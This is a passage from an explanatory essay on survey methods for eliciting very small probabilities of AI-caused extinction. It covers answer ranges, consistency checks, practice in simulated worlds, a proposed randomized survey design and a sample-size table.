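In a comment on the same announcement, Stan Pinsent proposed asking first for the order of magnitude. Respondents would choose between ranges such as "1 in 10 to 1 in 100" and "1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000", then narrow down their answer. They would not need to know anything about lightning, and the answer options would give 0.01% as much space as 1%.

The magnifier scale for medical risks used the same spacing below 1%. But any list of ranges has to end somewhere, and where it ends may suggest to respondents what a very small answer looks like, as the shortened list of examples may have done in the XPT's public survey. If so, a survey that stops at 1 in 10,000 will produce higher answers than one that stops at 1 in a billion. Researchers could test this by giving each list to half of the respondents, with "less likely than any of these" as the last option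 on both.

Pinsent also argued that people are more likely to say 0.001% when they believe 0.000001% than the other way round, because they rarely think about events as unlikely as 1 in 100 million. Morris describes an argument that if forecasters cannot tell the two numbers apart, a government should be cautious and treat a forecast of 0.000001% for a catastrophe as if it were 0.001%. If Pinsent is right about the direction of the errors, most such corrections would make the forecasts worse. Nobody knows whether he is right, because checking would require knowing people's true beliefs from some other source.

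### Checking related answers against each other

Researchers can test whether answers are consistent without knowing which are accurate. Forecasters contradict themselves if they give a higher chance of extinction from AI by 2030 than by 2100, or a higher chance of extinction from AI than from all causes. Karger and colleagues want forecasters to practise avoiding such contradictions, and think these checks are especially valuable for extreme events, where evidence about accuracy is scarce.

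Pinsent suggested showing people what their answers imply. Someone who gives a 1% chance of extinction from biological causes and 0.8% from natural pandemics would read that they attribute 80% of the biological risk to natural pandemics. If that seemed wrong, they could change either number.

There is good evidence that consistent people make better forecasts. In several studies, researchers tested people's consistency and gave more weight to the forecasts of those who did well, which made the combined forecasts more than 30% more accurate than a simple average. But consistent answers can still be far from the truth. The public's median answers in the XPT passed the basic consistency test in both formats, so such a test would not have helped researchers choose between 2% and 1 in 30 million.

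It could also anchor respondents to their own first answer. Suppose someone gives extinction from all causes a 1% chance, and then gives extinction from AI 2%. They can fix the contradiction by raising the first answer or lowering the second, and may keep whichever they gave first. A survey that starts with all causes could then get lower estimates for AI than one that starts with AI. Researchers should ask the questions in random order and keep both the original and revised answers.

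### Practice in simulated worlds

A computer simulation can give forecasters the feedback that real life does not. Researchers could build an imaginary world with epidemics or wars, run it a million times and count how often its population dies out. Forecasters would study the world, estimate the chance and see the true figure immediately. This would make it easy to test whether someone can tell 1% from 0.1%.

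Karger and colleagues recommend such practice before people forecast existential risks. They want it to include both stable worlds, where problems tend to correct themselves, and worlds where a small change can grow out of control. Training can help with ordinary forecasts. In the Good Judgment Project, people randomly assigned to an hour of training in probability forecast more accurately than the others.

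A skill learned in a simulation may not carry over to forecasts about AI. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that a century of research has found it hard to transfer training even between subjects that differ only on the surface. Also, if one practice world in a thousand ends in disaster, a trainee may start to think of 1 in 1,000 as the normal chance of disaster. Trainers could test for this by varying the frequency of disasters between groups and comparing their later answers about AI.

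Morris announced in September 2023 that the Forecasting Research Institute would test top forecasters in simulated worlds and check whether their judgements of tiny probabilities contradicted each other. The institute was also testing new ways of asking for such probabilities. Its report on the resolved XPT questions, published after July 2025, still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts as future work. The institute does not appear to have published results from human forecasters since.

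The institute has published a related test of language models, *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026). It used a simulated world, where the models could not have seen the answers during training, and data series that grow faster and faster but may suddenly change course. On such problems, more capable models made worse forecasts of the range of possible outcomes. Simulated worlds can therefore expose errors that are hard to see elsewhere, but the test does not show how people would perform or whether practice would help them.

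### A design for the next survey

A survey can measure how question format affects the probabilities people give for AI catastrophe, even without a perfect method of asking. It should randomly assign respondents to the six combinations of unit and examples described earlier, and give them all the same definition of extinction and the same date.

The answer box should accept decimals, and the instructions should say so without giving an example such as "0.001%", which could anchor people's answers. Anyone who enters zero should get a follow-up question about whether they mean that extinction is impossible or that the chance is too small to be worth stating. The 1-in-X groups cannot enter zero, so they should get "impossible" as a separate option.

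Each respondent should then answer again in the other unit. The survey would show both answers in both units, for example "You first answered 2%, which is 1 in 50. You then answered 1 in 30 million, which is about 0.0000033%." Respondents could keep either answer, choose a new one or say they have no definite number in mind. The wording should not suggest that the lower or the later answer is better.

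People may produce their second answer by converting the first, so only the first answers can cleanly show the effect of the unit. The later answers would show what people do when they notice a conflict. If most of those who wrote 2% and then 1 in 30 million keep the second answer, the percent format probably kept them from expressing a belief that the chance is tiny. If they choose at random or say they have no number in mind, neither answer deserves much weight.

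The survey could end by asking about a few events of known frequency, such as deaths from bee and wasp stings. Researchers could then check whether respondents who estimate these frequencies accurately answer the AI question differently from other respondents. These questions should come last so that respondents do not use them as examples when answering the main question.

### The number of respondents

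Because individuals differ so much, the groups must be fairly large. Researchers should compare the answers in orders of magnitude, since an average of percentages would hardly register a change from 0.1% to 0.001%. If *s* is the standard deviation of the answers and *d* is the difference that the researchers want to detect, both in orders of magnitude, the number of people needed in each group is about:

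n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/d²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*. A standard deviation of 2.5 is a reasonable guess, because 88 people's answers would then typically span about 12 orders of magnitude, close to the 11 among the XPT's superforecasters. With that value, detecting a difference of half an order of magnitude takes about 390 people per group.

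| Difference to detect | As a ratio between answers | People per group | People in six groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of an order | 1.8 | 1,568 | 9,408 |
| Half an order | 3.2 | 392 | 2,352 |
| One order | 10 | 98 | 588 |
| Two orders | 100 | 25 | 150 |

Dividing the XPT's 169 experts and superforecasters would give groups of about 28, enough to detect a 75-fold difference between two groups but not a tenfold one. A survey the size of the latest ESPAI, with 1,580 respondents, could detect a fourfold difference. Testing whether rare examples have a stronger effect in one unit than in the other would take twice as many people per group, because it compares four groups instead of two.

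Answers of zero complicate the calculation, since zero has no order of magnitude. If one person in ten writes 0%, replacing those answers with 1 in a quadrillion instead of 1 in a billion lowers the group's average by 0.6 orders of magnitude, which is more than the difference the survey is meant to detect. The researchers could avoid the problem by ranking all the answers, with zeros lowest, and comparing the groups' ranks.

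Survey organizers should publish every answer without names, along with the unit, examples and question order used. They should also report each group's quartiles, its share of exact zeros, and its shares above 1%, 0.1% and 1 in a million. The median alone is not enough, because a median of 1% could come from a group in which nearly everyone wrote 1% or from one split between 20% and 1 in a billion, with a few answers of 1% in the middle.
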